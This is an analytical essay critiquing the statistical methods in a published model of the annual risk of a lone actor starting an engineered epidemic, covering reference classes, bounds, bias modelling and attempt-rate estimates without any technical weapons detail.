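A bomb kills people who are near it, so a larger death toll needs a bigger bomb, a more crowded place or more bombs. An epidemic's death toll depends much more on whether each infected person infects more than one other. If a release infects ten people and each case leads to 0.9 more on average, the outbreak ends after about 100 cases. If each case leads to 1.5 more, the outbreak may die out early by luck, but otherwise it grows until immunity, changes in behaviour or public health measures stop it. We should therefore expect many tiny outbreaks and a few enormous ones, with fewer in between than a power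 law fitted to bombings would suggest.

Clauset and Woodard separately estimated the chance of a chemical or biological attack that killed as many people as 9/11 at 2.3% over the 40 years, with an interval from 0% to 8.5%. They explain that such attacks can be very large but have been rare at every size. Because the estimate combines chemical and biological attacks, it cannot distinguish the risk of a mass poisoning from that of an epidemic. Clauset and Woodard also consider the lack of models that explain how attacks happen a particular problem for CBRN events.

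Taken literally, the central estimate of Reich and Porter's curve for attacks with more than 100 deaths has a hard maximum of roughly 3,000 to 4,000 deaths, so an attack that killed 10,000 people would be impossible. That maximum comes from an uncertain fit to 33 attacks with conventional weapons, and the physical limits of bombs and hijacked aircraft don't limit how far a virus can spread.

JASON assumed in its extrapolation that rare events lie on a continuum with common ones. That is debatable for 9/11 and much less plausible for an engineered epidemic, which would differ from past attacks in kind as well as size. Righetti estimates the death toll from natural epidemics, which at least spread in the right way, but he cannot use them to estimate how often someone will manage to start one.

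## Heists, assassination plots, error rates and expert opinion as substitutes for data

Righetti's remaining evidence on operational success has little to do with biological weapons. He compares a lone actor's chances with those of presidential assassins, professional thieves and people doing unfamiliar technical work, and adds the opinions of experts and forecasters.

| Comparison | Result | How Righetti uses it |
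|---|---|---|
| Plots against American presidents since the Second World War | 2 of 32 injured the target (6%) | Lower bound |
| Elaborate heists | 18 of 23 succeeded (78%) | Upper bound |
| A 30% error rate on each of four steps | 24%, which he rounds to 25% | Rough estimate |
| Survey on one operational step | About 1% to 10% | Lower bound |

### Plots against presidents

The 32 plots come from an online encyclopedia's list of known attempts. Righetti chose them because presidents have very heavy security. He doubts that the operational side of an epidemic attack is harder than assassinating a president, so he expects more than 6% of attempts to succeed at it.

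With so few successes, the rate is sensitive to which attacks are counted. The two successes are evidently the killing of John F. Kennedy in 1963 and the wounding of Ronald Reagan in 1981. Including Donald Trump, whom a gunman wounded in 2024 while he was out of office, would raise the rate to 9%. The Wilson interval for 2 of 32 runs from 2% to 20%.

Righetti says there could be many undocumented plots. Nearly all of these must be failures, because the public would find out if a president were injured. If the list contains half of all plots, the true success rate is 3%, and if it contains a tenth, the rate is 0.6%. The recorded 6% is therefore probably too high even for assassins, which is a problem for a lower bound.

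The bound can still hold if the virus-builder's operational task is much easier than an assassin's. That seems likely. The Secret Service knows exactly whom it has to protect, and many of the plotters were probably not very capable, whereas operational success concerns people who have already mastered difficult laboratory work. But this is a judgement about relative difficulty, and the 32 plots don't help us make it. (Righetti also uses them to estimate how often people try.)

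### Elaborate heists

*The Perfect Heist* (Lafleur, Purvis and colleagues, 2015) studied 23 thefts and attempted thefts of cash, gold, jewels and art. Most of the researchers worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which helps secure American nuclear materials. Attacks on nuclear sites are too rare to provide much data, so they looked at other crimes that required careful planning against strong security. Some of the thieves planned for more than two years and spent hundreds of thousands of dollars.

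The 78% success rate in the heist sample mostly reflects how many failures the researchers decided to include. They drew on published lists of the most notorious heists, but none of the five failures appears on any of the seven lists they checked. They added the failures because unsuccessful attempts also provide information about thieves' methods. A sample taken only from the lists would have had a success rate of 100%, and one with 18 failures instead of five would have had a rate of 50%.

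Righetti recognises this kind of selection bias and uses the figure only as an upper bound. Both this sample and the assassination plots overstate success, but the bias is less serious here because it only makes the upper bound looser, whereas it can make the lower bound drawn from the assassination plots wrong.

The upper bound still depends on the assumption that a lone actor would do no better than these thieves. That is reasonable in most respects, because the typical thief was an experienced career criminal and two to eight people usually took part at the scene. Heists with known or suspected insider help also outnumbered those carried out by outsiders alone by six to one. But thieves have to defeat guards and alarms, which a lone actor may never face.

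Lafleur and colleagues count a heist as successful if the thieves removed the valuables, even if the police caught them later. This definition suits the comparison quite well, because an epidemic could continue after the attacker's arrest.

Other researchers have been reluctant to generalise from these cases even to other thefts. *The science of art theft* points out that museum art heists make up only 8.7% of the sample and argues that its conclusions cannot be extrapolated to art theft.

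### Error rates for unfamiliar tasks

For his third comparison, Righetti uses the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which gives typical error rates for different kinds of task. The highest rate he cites is about 30%, for new and complex problems. He applies it to four operational steps: getting controlled material, setting up a working laboratory, avoiding detection and dispersal. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is

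(1 − 0.3)^4 = 24%

In heists, assassination plots and catastrophic attacks, an inexperienced person has to solve several difficult problems in succession. The estimated chance of success depends heavily on the error rate and the number of steps. Righetti's main text describes four operational challenges, but his appendix describes three. The appendix also gives novice error rates that imply very different results.

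| Error rate per step | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (novices on routine tasks) | 78% | 72% |
| 30% (new and complex problems) | 34% | 24% |
| 64% (novices on complex tasks) | 5% | 2% |

The method gave even less stable results when Righetti used it as a rough check on novices' chances of success in the laboratory. He borrowed error rates from sources that included HEART, ultrasound examinations and glider accidents, and he divided the work variously into 14 sections, 100 actions or 1,000 smaller actions. The results ranged from almost zero to 85%, though he treated the high ones only as upper bounds.

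Multiplying the probabilities of each step as if they were independent usually makes the estimate too low. Righetti gives the example of a surgeon who has completed ten operations without a mistake. That surgeon is probably better than average, and so more likely to succeed in the eleventh. Suppose half of all plotters have a 95% chance at each of four operational steps and the other half have a 45% chance. Multiplying the average chance of 70% across the four steps gives 24%, but 43% of plotters complete all four, because the capable ones tend to pass every step.

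A related mistake is the *multiple-stage fallacy*. An analyst breaks an event into many steps, gives each a modest probability without properly assuming that the earlier steps succeeded, and ends up with a product that is far too small. Righetti says he wants to avoid this when choosing his final number.

People can also correct their mistakes. If plotters had two independent tries at each step, with a 30% error rate on each try, 69% of them would succeed instead of 24%. However, some failures, such as arrest, do not allow a second try. The 24% figure reasonably illustrates how several moderate obstacles combine, but it is not evidence of how hard these particular obstacles are.

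### The reference class problem

All these comparisons face what philosophers call the *reference class problem*. A single event belongs to many classes, and the outcome may have a different frequency in each. A biologist's plot to release a virus is an attempt by an individual to obtain a biological weapon (21% successful in START's data), a crime that requires long planning (78% in the heist sample) and an act of political violence that is unlikely to succeed (6% for attempts on presidents). The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who equated probability with frequency, recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics.

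Reichenbach's rule often fails to identify a single class. We could narrow "violent plots" to lone actors or to people with scientific training, and have decent statistics for each group but none for lone actors with scientific training. If the two groups have different success rates, the rule gives us no way to choose between them. If an event is unprecedented, narrowing the class far enough always leaves it with no past cases.

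Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that abandoning the frequency view does not solve this problem. Suppose a probability is just a person's degree of belief. If beliefs only have to be consistent, someone could believe almost anything about the virus plot, and the theory would give no guidance. If beliefs also have to fit the evidence, we need to know which evidence counts, so we again have to choose a reference class.

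Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The chance of success can be 6% given a presidential assassination plot and 78% given a famous heist, without contradiction. He concedes that this does not settle which conditional probability should guide our decisions.

Analysts can use many reference classes and check whether the resulting estimates agree. This helps when the classes have different biases, but public records of assassination plots and heists both over-represent successes. Averaging the two estimates would not remove that bias.

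Another option is to give more weight to the class that is more like Righetti's lone actors. Equal weights on the 6% for assassination plots and the 78% for heists give 42%. Giving the assassination plots three times the weight of the heists gives 24%, and the reverse gives 60%. Assassins are more like the lone actors in that they often work alone, but thieves are more like them in that they plan for months. Lafleur and colleagues quote a similar warning from Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security, that placing thieves on a single scale of capability is a substantial simplification because they differ in several ways at once.

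An analyst can also choose the class before looking at the numbers. This prevents choosing a class for its answer and would settle details such as whether to count attacks on former presidents, but it doesn't ensure that the class is a good one. Someone who had committed in advance to "sophisticated thefts", for example, could have used either Sandia's 23 cases or the 121 that analysts at the RAND Corporation collected in 1980, when they also used ordinary crimes as substitutes for nuclear theft. The two sets are quite different. All but one of RAND's cases involved less than $30 million in 2012 dollars, while 78% of Sandia's involved more. Teams of one to three people carried out 45% of RAND's cases and 18% of Sandia's.

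*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million drivers can compare its predictions with the claims from any large group of them and correct the errors. Nobody can do this for engineered epidemics, because there are no outcomes to compare with predictions.

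Such distant comparisons seem most defensible when used to set bounds. A bound requires judging only that one task is harder than another, which is easier than judging how similar the two are. However, the resulting range is very wide, in this case 6% to 78%, and each bound needs a separate check that selection bias does not push it the wrong way.

### Asking experts and forecasters

Survey respondents choose their own evidence, and each may have a different reference class in mind. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, raises this problem with a proposal to treat medical probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. He argues that the proposal doesn't solve the real difficulty, which is deciding which objective considerations are relevant.

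Williams and colleagues conducted their 2025 survey for the Forecasting Research Institute. They recruited the 46 experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a professional consortium for engineering biology, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity alone and 17% in laboratory biology alone. Most (78%) had doctorates. The researchers invited the 22 superforecasters for their strong results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

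The main question was the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change it. The median expert put the baseline at 0.3%. Righetti also used answers to more specific questions, including how likely science graduates were to be able to complete one operational step, obtaining the genetic material for a dangerous influenza virus.

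The experts' median estimates ranged from about 1% to 10%, with the 10% assuming that suppliers have no legal duty to screen orders. Righetti records this as ">1–10%", a lower bound, because the experts were asked about any science graduate, while his model requires the rate among those who could already do the laboratory work.

The survey answer hardly limits the share of people with laboratory ability who could obtain the material, because they are only about 1% of science graduates in his model. The overall figure would be 10% if all of them and 9.1% of other graduates could obtain it, or if none of them and 10.1% of the others could. Treating 10% as a lower bound therefore depends entirely on assuming that people with laboratory ability are more likely to be able to obtain the material. That is plausible, since a trained biologist is more likely to have a legitimate reason to order it.

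The question also covers only one step. Operational success requires every step, so a group's chance of success cannot be higher than its chance of completing that one. A capable graduate with a 50% chance at this step and an 80% chance at each of three others would succeed overall 26% of the time, the figure Righetti uses for science graduates. Accounting for the other steps lowers the estimate and adjusting for ability raises it, so 10% is a lower bound on overall success only if the adjustment for ability is larger.

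A large cluster of experts gave answers much higher than the median, and some of them cited private studies that had tested suppliers' defences. If those studies were sound, the experts who knew about them deserve more weight than the rest, but a median weights all respondents equally. Outsiders also cannot check the studies.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored experts' and superforecasters' 2022 forecasts on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall.

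In a test closer to this subject, superforecasters were more accurate than either biosecurity experts or virology experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts predicted the results of a laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 12% of participants working without AI would succeed at three core tasks, but only 7% did. The trial measured laboratory skill rather than the ability to obtain materials, so it gives only a weak reason to think the 10% is too high as well.

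## Combining the sources into one estimate of operational success

Righetti uses his judgement to combine nine figures for operational success, which range from a lower bound of 1% to an upper bound of 80%. He concludes that novices in general would succeed about 20% of the time [10% to 60%]. He raises the estimate for people who could already build a virus in a laboratory, to 26% [10% to 70%] for science graduates and 65% [40% to 100%] for people with doctorates in laboratory biology.

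He gives no formula for either step, so to check the result we have to look at what each figure measures and try other ways of combining them.

### What each figure measures

| Source and cases | Event counted | Figure and how Righetti uses it | May be too high because | May be too low because |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START: 48 attempts by individuals to get biological agents | Obtained the agent | 21%, best guess of about 20% | Many failures go unrecorded, and delivery is still to come | It counts technical failures and police stings |
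| Carus: 14 terrorist perpetrators | Obtained the agent | 57%, ceiling | Many failures go unrecorded, and delivery is still to come | It counts technical failures |
| Leakage studies: 55 and 120 lone actors | Kept specific plans secret | 74% to 79%, ceiling of 75% | Quiet plotters can fail | Leakers can succeed |
| Survival times: American federal defendants | Stayed free for a year | 50% to 80%, ceiling | Serial attackers and idle years lengthen the times | People never caught are missing |
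| Global Terrorism Database: 24,500 attacks | Killed someone | 11% and 25%, floor of 10% to 30% | Plots foiled early are missing | Many attackers did not mean to kill |
| Plots against presidents: 32 | Injured the target | 6%, floor | Many failures go unrecorded | Presidents have exceptional protection |
| Heists: 23 | Removed the valuables | 78%, ceiling | The sample favours famous successes by professionals | Thieves face guards and alarms |
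| Error rates: no cases | Completed four assumed steps | 24%, best guess of about 25% | Novices may make more errors | Able people tend to pass every step, and some errors allow a second try |
| Survey: 46 experts on science graduates | Could complete one step | 1% to 10%, floor | Other steps remain | Most graduates could not do the laboratory work |

None of the nine figures has people able to build a virus as its denominator, and most cover only part of the operational task.

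We have to multiply the rates for separate stages, not average them. If 60% of plotters get what they need, 70% of those avoid arrest and 60% of those deliver the weapon, 25% succeed overall, whereas averaging the three rates would give 63%.

The overall success rate for a group of people therefore can't be higher than their rate for any one stage. The 25% figure for lethal attacks in Europe mostly measures delivery. If all those attackers had meant to kill, it would be an upper bound on operational success, but Righetti uses it as a lower bound.

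Unrecorded failures push five of the nine figures upwards: START's, Carus's, and those for lethal attacks, presidents and heists. Other biases push the same figures downwards, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. Even if they did, correcting for them would make the estimate less certain. Suppose one bias doubles the estimated odds of success, another halves them, and each correction could independently be wrong by a factor of two. The central estimate would stay the same, but it could now be wrong by a factor of about 2.7.

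### What the bounds allow

In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026), the economist Charles Manski combines studies by keeping only the values compatible with all of them, rather than by averaging. In his example, one medical study implies that between 40% and 70% of patients survive, another 20% to 60%, and a third at least 50%, so the combined result is 50% to 60%. Statisticians call a quantity *partially identified* when the data are compatible with more than one value of it (*A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023).

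We can do the same with Righetti's floors and ceilings. Some of them are ranges, so the answer depends on which end we use.

| How we read the bounds | Highest floor | Lowest ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Strict end of each range | 30% (lethal attacks) | 50% (survival times) |
| Loose end of each range | 10% (lethal attacks) | 57% (Carus) |
| Loose end, with weaker ceilings from Carus and leakage | 10% (lethal attacks) | 78% (heists) |

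Reading the bounds strictly leaves a range of 30% to 50%. This excludes both of Righetti's best guesses, 20% and 25%, so he presumably did not mean the bounds that strictly. Reading them loosely leaves 10% to 57%, almost the same as his interval for novices in general.

The last row allows for the small size of Carus's list, which has only 14 names and a Wilson interval that reaches 79%. It also assumes that half the people who leak specifics attack anyway, which raises the leakage ceiling to 87%. With both changes, the bounds leave a range of roughly 10% to 80%, which rules out very little.

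Intersecting the ranges from several sources can exclude the true value if even one bound is wrong. If Righetti had included the 76% leakage figure from Hamm and Spaaij, it would have implied a ceiling of 24%. No value can satisfy both that ceiling and a floor of 30%, so at least one of them would have to be wrong. But a false bound often leaves some overlap, and then the only sign of the error is a narrow range, which can look like precision. Adding a source can narrow the range but never widen it, so the chance of excluding the true value grows as an analyst adds doubtful bounds.

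The lower bounds are less reliable than the upper bounds. Unrecorded failures make the true success rate lower than the recorded one, so an upper bound still holds but a lower bound may be false. This problem affects both the 6% for presidents and the 10% for lethal attacks, while the survey's 10% is limited because it covers only one step. Someone who rejects all of these arguments has no basis for a lower bound above zero.

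Intersecting the ranges also assumes that every source estimates the same true value. In an example from *Measurement Error in Meta-Analysis (MEMA)* (2020), the intersection runs from 0.8 to 2.0, but it widens to between 0.6 and 2.9 if the true value can vary between studies. If we let each of Righetti's reference classes differ from the target by up to 10 percentage points, the strict range of 30% to 50% widens to 20% to 60%, which again includes both of his best guesses.

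The usual complaint is that bounds are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers in 1953 and gave them up for this reason, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference*. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) calls Manski's approach principled and coherent but objects to reporting only the bounds, because two datasets can produce the same bounds even when one contains much stronger evidence about part of the population. Here, reporting only a range of 10% to 80% would leave out the 21% success rate of the CBRN cases closest to the scenario.

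### From plotters in general to people who can build a virus

Several reviewers of a draft told Righetti that laboratory and operational success probably go together. The model multiplies the two, so the second must be a conditional probability:

P(both) = P(laboratory success) × P(operational success, given laboratory success)

Righetti adjusts the rate for novices upwards because people who master the virology tend to be unusually able. He makes this adjustment by judgement, instead of adding a correlation, to keep the model simple. He sets the rate for doctorate-holders higher still, partly because their purchases would look less suspicious.

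The right size for the adjustment depends on how strongly laboratory success indicates that a person is highly capable. Suppose a tenth of science graduates are highly capable and have a 50% chance of operational success, while the rest have a 17% chance. The rate for all graduates is then about 20%.

| Share of laboratory successes that come from the capable tenth | Operational success among those who succeed in the laboratory |
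|---|---|
| 10% | 20% |
| 28% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 43% |
| 100% | 50% |

In the top row, capable people succeed in the laboratory no more often than anyone else. Laboratory success is then a matter of luck, so no adjustment is needed, an exception Righetti mentions in a footnote. In this example, moving from 20% to 26% requires only a modest link between the two kinds of success, but moving to 50% requires every laboratory success to come from the capable tenth.

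Another reason to adjust upwards is that START's 38 failures probably include many technical ones, which the model already counts under laboratory success. This applies even if laboratory success is luck. If half the failures were technical, the success rate among the remaining cases would be 10 of 29, or 34%. The same correction applies to Carus's list and to bombs that failed to explode, but not to the survival times.

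The length of the project lowers the estimate, however, because most of the science graduates who succeed in the laboratory would have spent at least a year on it, giving the police a long time to notice them. On the figures derived earlier from Kaplan's data, 88% of plotters would avoid arrest for three months but only 33% for a year. The drop may be smaller for an unknown biologist than for Kaplan's jihadists, but a year of work surely carries more risk than three months. Righetti does not adjust for this, and doing so could cancel much of the gain from ability.

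If able people succeed more often, a floor on the success rate of plotters in general also applies to virus-builders, but a ceiling may not, so Righetti's 65% for doctorate-holders can exceed the 57% ceiling from Carus without contradicting it. For the same reason, most of Righetti's ceilings do little to constrain the estimate for doctorate-holders, who account for about three-quarters of the attacks in his baseline. The 65% is mostly his own judgement.

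The reviewers broadly agreed with Righetti's ranges for operational success, except for people without science degrees. For that group, their median range was 5.5% to 40%, while Righetti used 10% to 70%, the same range he used for science graduates. One could defend using the same range by arguing that someone who rebuilds a virus without scientific training must be exceptional, so the adjustment for ability should be larger.

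### Several versions of the same number

Righetti's report contains at least four different values for science graduates.

| Place in the report | Science graduates | Biology doctorates |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | 50% | "Somewhat higher" |
| Table of estimates | 26% [10% to 70%] | 65% [40% to 100%] |
| Implied by the numbers of people in that table | 40% (100,000 of 250,000) | 67% (22,000 of 33,000) |
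| Executive summary | 33% | 67% |

Most of the differences probably come from summarising one distribution in different ways. Righetti often assumes a lognormal distribution, whose median is the geometric midpoint of its 90% interval. For an interval from 10% to 70%, that is

√(0.10 × 0.70) = 26%

The mean is higher than the median because the distribution has a long upper tail. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). Here σ is ln(7) ÷ 3.29, or 0.59, so the mean is about 32%, close to the 33% in the executive summary.

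Righetti says he fits quantities like success rates to a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 100%, because a lognormal distribution can exceed 100%. A beta distribution with the same 90% interval has a mean of about 38%. His figures imply similar rates of 40% for science graduates and 38% for everyone else (49,000 of 130,000), so the simulation probably uses an average nearer 40% than 26%.

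The numbers of people who could succeed at both the laboratory and the operational work add up to 171,000 across the three groups, but the table gives a total of 89,000. The same explanation applies here, since the group figures look like means and the total like a median, and medians of skewed distributions don't generally sum to the median of the total.

None of this explains the 50%. It may have survived from an earlier draft.

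Four summary tables also label the row as the share who would still be caught or stopped. That label must be a mistake, because it would mean that 67% of doctorate-holders would be stopped, compared with 26% or 33% of science graduates, which contradicts the argument in the text. It would also leave 11,000 capable doctorate-holders instead of 22,000.

These discrepancies have little effect on the baseline. With the other factors at their central values, raising operational success from 26% to 50% for everyone without a doctorate raises the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.19%. The chance is 0.09% with all three groups at the bottom of their intervals and 0.28% with all three at the top. That threefold range is small compared with the seventyfold range in Righetti's final result, to which the attempt rate contributes far more than operational success does. In his scenario of AI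 assistance, most attackers have no doctorate, so using 50% instead of 26% matters more, raising the annual chance from about 1.1% to 2.0%.

### The same cases in several sources

The nine figures share many of their cases, so the fact that they point to a similar range is weaker support than it looks. Ted Kaczynski, for example, is in the leakage studies, and Righetti uses him both as an example of a lone actor and as one of the few people who might have wanted to cause an epidemic. Most of the people Schuurman and colleagues studied came from a list by Gill, Horgan and Deckert, which Righetti also uses to judge how long plotters persevere.

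Aum Shinrikyo appears even more often. Righetti cites its failed botulinum work to show that operational steps are hard and its failed anthrax work to show that laboratory steps are hard. He also uses one of its scientists as evidence when estimating how often anyone tries, and START's database includes the cult's attempts. If Aum was unusually incompetent, its incompetence lowers the estimates of both laboratory and operational success.

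We can estimate how much the overlap costs. If *n* estimates are equally uncertain and the errors in any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth as much as

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent estimates. With nine estimates and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. Shared cases are only one source of correlation. All the databases rely heavily on what reporters and prosecutors chose to make public, and the same analyst judged how relevant each one was.

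### Too many steps

The 25% estimate from error rates has a different problem, which is that it depends on how finely an analyst divides the work. If Righetti had split each of his four steps in two and kept the 30% error rate per step, the estimate would have fallen from 24% to 6%, although the task would be the same.

This is one way to commit the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to under 2%. By the same logic, Trump should have had a 25% chance once he had passed four stages, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Arbital accepts that a low initial forecast may have been reasonable. The mistake was to assume that a candidate who had passed four stages would still have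 only a 50% chance at each of the others.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk) replied to this criticism after his breakdown of the chances of cryonics working was cited as an "egregious example". He quotes the charge that people favour middling probabilities, so a sceptic can push any estimate towards zero by listing more stages. Kaufman agrees that people can misuse the method.

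But multiplying the probabilities of the steps is sound if those probabilities are right. If a step with a 70% success rate is split into two equal halves, each half should get 84%, and the product will not change. Righetti guards against the fallacy by estimating operational success as a whole and treating the four-step calculation as one input among nine. His final model has few stages, and he adjusts for the link between the two kinds of success, so the fallacy is a more serious objection to the 25% than to his conclusion.

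### Weighting cases by similarity

Righetti narrows START's data from 581 attempts to the 48 by individuals seeking biological agents, which gives the other 533 no weight. Clark and Guarrieri's *Modeling Terrorist Attack Cycles as a Stochastic Process* (2020) takes an intermediate approach. It uses POICN, the earlier version of the same database, to model an attack as a series of stages from choosing a weapon to using it. At each stage a perpetrator might move on, give up or be stopped by the police.

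To simulate one type of perpetrator, they gave events by that type more weight and kept the other events at a lower weight. Keeping only the events that involved cults, for example, would have left 43 of the 517. They chose the weights themselves and note that other researchers might choose differently.

The choice of weights strongly affects the combined rate. In Righetti's counts, individuals obtained a weapon in 21 of 82 attempts (26%) and everyone else in 242 of 499 (48%). The combined rate is 37% if the individuals' cases carry half the total weight and 28% if they carry nine-tenths. Weighting reduces the error due to chance, but it brings back cases that the analyst had a reason to exclude. Many of those cases are attacks by insurgents, and Binder (2025) complains in a report for the Asymmetric Threats Analysis Center that researchers have conflated such attacks with terrorism for decades.

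Events that are similar in one respect may still not be comparable. Breiger and colleagues found that religious extremists were less likely than others to possess a CBRN weapon in their data as a whole, but more likely in a cluster of mostly recent chemical cases in South Asia. A typical case in that cluster was an acid attack on schoolgirls in Kandahar. A model that weights events by ideology alone would mix such attacks with quite different plots.

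Clark and Guarrieri's results also cannot be used directly as an estimate of operational success. They coded failure to make a working weapon as giving up, which puts technical failure and loss of interest in the same category.

### Giving each source a bias term

Medical researchers have a more formal way to combine flawed studies. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) separates two kinds of error. *Internal bias* is the difference between the study as carried out and an ideal version of it. *External bias* is the difference between the ideal study and the question the analyst wants to answer. In START's figure, unrecorded failures cause internal bias, and external bias arises because most of the cases involve toxins instead of viruses.

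Assessors estimate the size of each bias and how unsure they are about it. The analyst then corrects each study and gives it a weight of

1 ÷ (variance from chance + variance from internal bias + variance from external bias)

Turner and colleagues tried this on studies of a treatment for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood. The estimated effect became about 10% larger, and its variance almost tripled.

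A simpler method lowers the weight of poor studies without correcting their biases. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a version that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, studies based on registries 0.5 and case series 0.2. This method assumes that the biases average out to zero or that someone has already adjusted for them. It would not work here, because a heist sample full of famous successes raises the estimate even when given little weight.

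The table below applies the fuller method to four of Righetti's sources to estimate the chance of operational success for a science graduate who could already do the laboratory work. The corrections are illustrative guesses. They apply to the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) so that no corrected rate can exceed 100%. Each internal correction has a standard deviation of a factor of two, and each external correction has one of a factor of three.

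| Source | Recorded rate | Internal bias in the odds | External bias in the odds | Corrected rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| START, individuals and biological agents | 21% | 2 times too high | 3 times too low | 28% | 26% |
| Lethal attacks in Europe | 25% | 2 times too high | 3 times too low | 34% | 28% |
| Plots against presidents | 6% | 2 times too high | 5 times too low | 14% | 21% |
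| Heists | 78% | 3 times too high | 2 times too high | 38% | 24% |

For START, the recorded odds of success are 10 to 38, or 0.26. Halving them to account for unrecorded failures, then tripling the result to account for technical failures and low ability, gives odds of 0.39, which is a success rate of 28%.

Averaging the logarithms of the four corrected odds with these weights gives a combined rate of 28%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 55%. Turner and colleagues also add a term for unexplained differences between studies, but their formula gives a value of zero here. Without any bias terms, the same method gives an interval from 25% to 26%. The 21,500 European attacks would then get more than 99% of the weight, because a large sample has little chance error even if it fits the question poorly.

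An interval of 11% to 55% is still too narrow, because it treats the errors in the four sources as independent. An analyst who underestimates how many failures go unrecorded in one database probably makes the same mistake with the other sources. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors widens the interval to between 6% and 70%. Righetti's interval for science graduates is 10% to 70%.

That agreement is not independent confirmation, since the corrections are guesses made with knowledge of his numbers. Doubling all four corrected odds would raise the central estimate to 44%, and halving them would lower it to 16%. Assessors can also disagree about whether to include a source at all. In *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, a review that used this method, an assessor who thought studies of adults had no bearing on children could mark a very wide range of possible bias, which in effect gave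 those studies zero weight. Giving zero weight to the plots against presidents raises the estimate here from 28% to 33%.

Unlike bounds, bias terms give a central value, which an expected death toll requires. They also need more information. Manski's bounds require only the direction of each bias or a limit on its size, but bias terms require a size and an uncertainty for every source, which nobody has measured for these data. A mistake about one source shifts the estimate without ruling out the right answer, whereas a single false floor or ceiling can make the bounds exclude it.

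For science graduates, both methods are consistent with a probability of success anywhere from under 10% to about 70%, and the best guess of roughly 30% depends as much on the corrections as on the records. Neither method is much use for estimating the chances of doctorate-holders, because none of the nine sources includes observations of people like them. The most useful new evidence would probably be a direct test of one operational step. Righetti suggests authorised exercises that test how well suppliers' screening works in practice.

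## Estimating how often anyone tries

The chance of an attack depends on how many of the 97,500 capable people in Righetti's model decide to try. He counts someone as trying in a given year only if they put in at least a month of serious effort, because the laboratory work would take at least that long. This excludes people who merely tell a pollster that a pandemic would be good for the planet, or who would start one only if they could do it by pressing a button.

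He puts the attempt rate at 0.3 [0.03 to 3] per million per year for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 0.03 [0.003 to 0.3] for science graduates and 0.01 [0.003 to 0.3] for everyone else. Each interval covers a factor of a hundred, whereas operational success for doctorate-holders ranges only from 40% to 100%. If the factors are independent and roughly lognormal, the attempt rate accounts for about 61% of the variance in the logarithm of the chance that a doctorate-holder causes an epidemic, and operational success accounts for about 2%.

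### Thirteen cases

Righetti starts with the 13 cases, out of START's 48 lone biological cases since 1993, that did not involve toxins. Nobody knows the education of about half the people, but at least half of the others had a degree, so he assumes that half of the 13 were graduates. He then divides by 21 million people over 30 years:

(13 × 0.5) ÷ (21 million × 30) ≈ 1 in 100 million per year

That is 0.01 per million. If the education data are equally incomplete for the 13, the "half" is based on three or four known graduates. START's public search tool shows only some of the database's variables, so anyone checking this has to request the full data, as Righetti did.

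The numerator and denominator don't quite match. Righetti's appendix includes people with any degree, but the 21 million are science graduates and biology doctorates who could afford the equipment. Only about a fifth of American bachelor's degrees are in science and engineering. If the same share of the graduates among the 13 had such degrees, the rate would fall to 1 in 500 million. But there were fewer science graduates in the 1990s than now, and correcting for that would raise the rate.

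A bigger problem is that the 13 people may not have wanted an epidemic, since some agents, such as anthrax, don't spread from person to person. Righetti accepts that this makes the rate too high, but also thinks the database misses many attempts. He judges that the two errors mostly cancel, but doesn't estimate the size of either.

### Who would have wanted an epidemic

Rose Hadshar, whose estimates of planning times Righetti uses, compiled a database of organisations that had pursued CBRN agents. She tried to judge whether each would have pursued a pandemic agent if modern biology had made it feasible. She found one strong case, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones: al-Qaeda, Islamic State, the Aryan Republican Army, RISE, the World Islamic Front for Fighting Jews and Christians, and some unnamed Christian millenarian groups.

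After allowing for her doubts and for education, Hadshar estimated about 2.5 cases between 1970 and 2024, or one attempt per year for every 450 million graduates. Counting only Aum would lower the rate to one for every 1.1 billion. Counting Aum and the two-thirds of possible cases that involved a science graduate would raise it to about one for every 230 million.

Righetti treats Hadshar's figure as a lower bound on the attempt rate, because her cases don't include plots that ended early. But the named cases are all organisations, and his scenario excludes groups of more than five. Elsewhere, he cites al-Qaeda and Islamic State as groups that directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax instead of anything transmissible. There may be no known lone actors who clearly fit his scenario.

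### What a few cases can tell us

If attempts are independent and happen at a constant average rate, the number in a given period follows a *Poisson distribution*. When the expected number is λ, the chance of seeing exactly *k* is

P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

Suppose we observe two attempts. The 95% interval for the expected number then runs from 0.24 to 7.2, a factor of 30. There would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more attempts if the expected number were 0.24, and the same chance of seeing two or fewer if it were 7.2.

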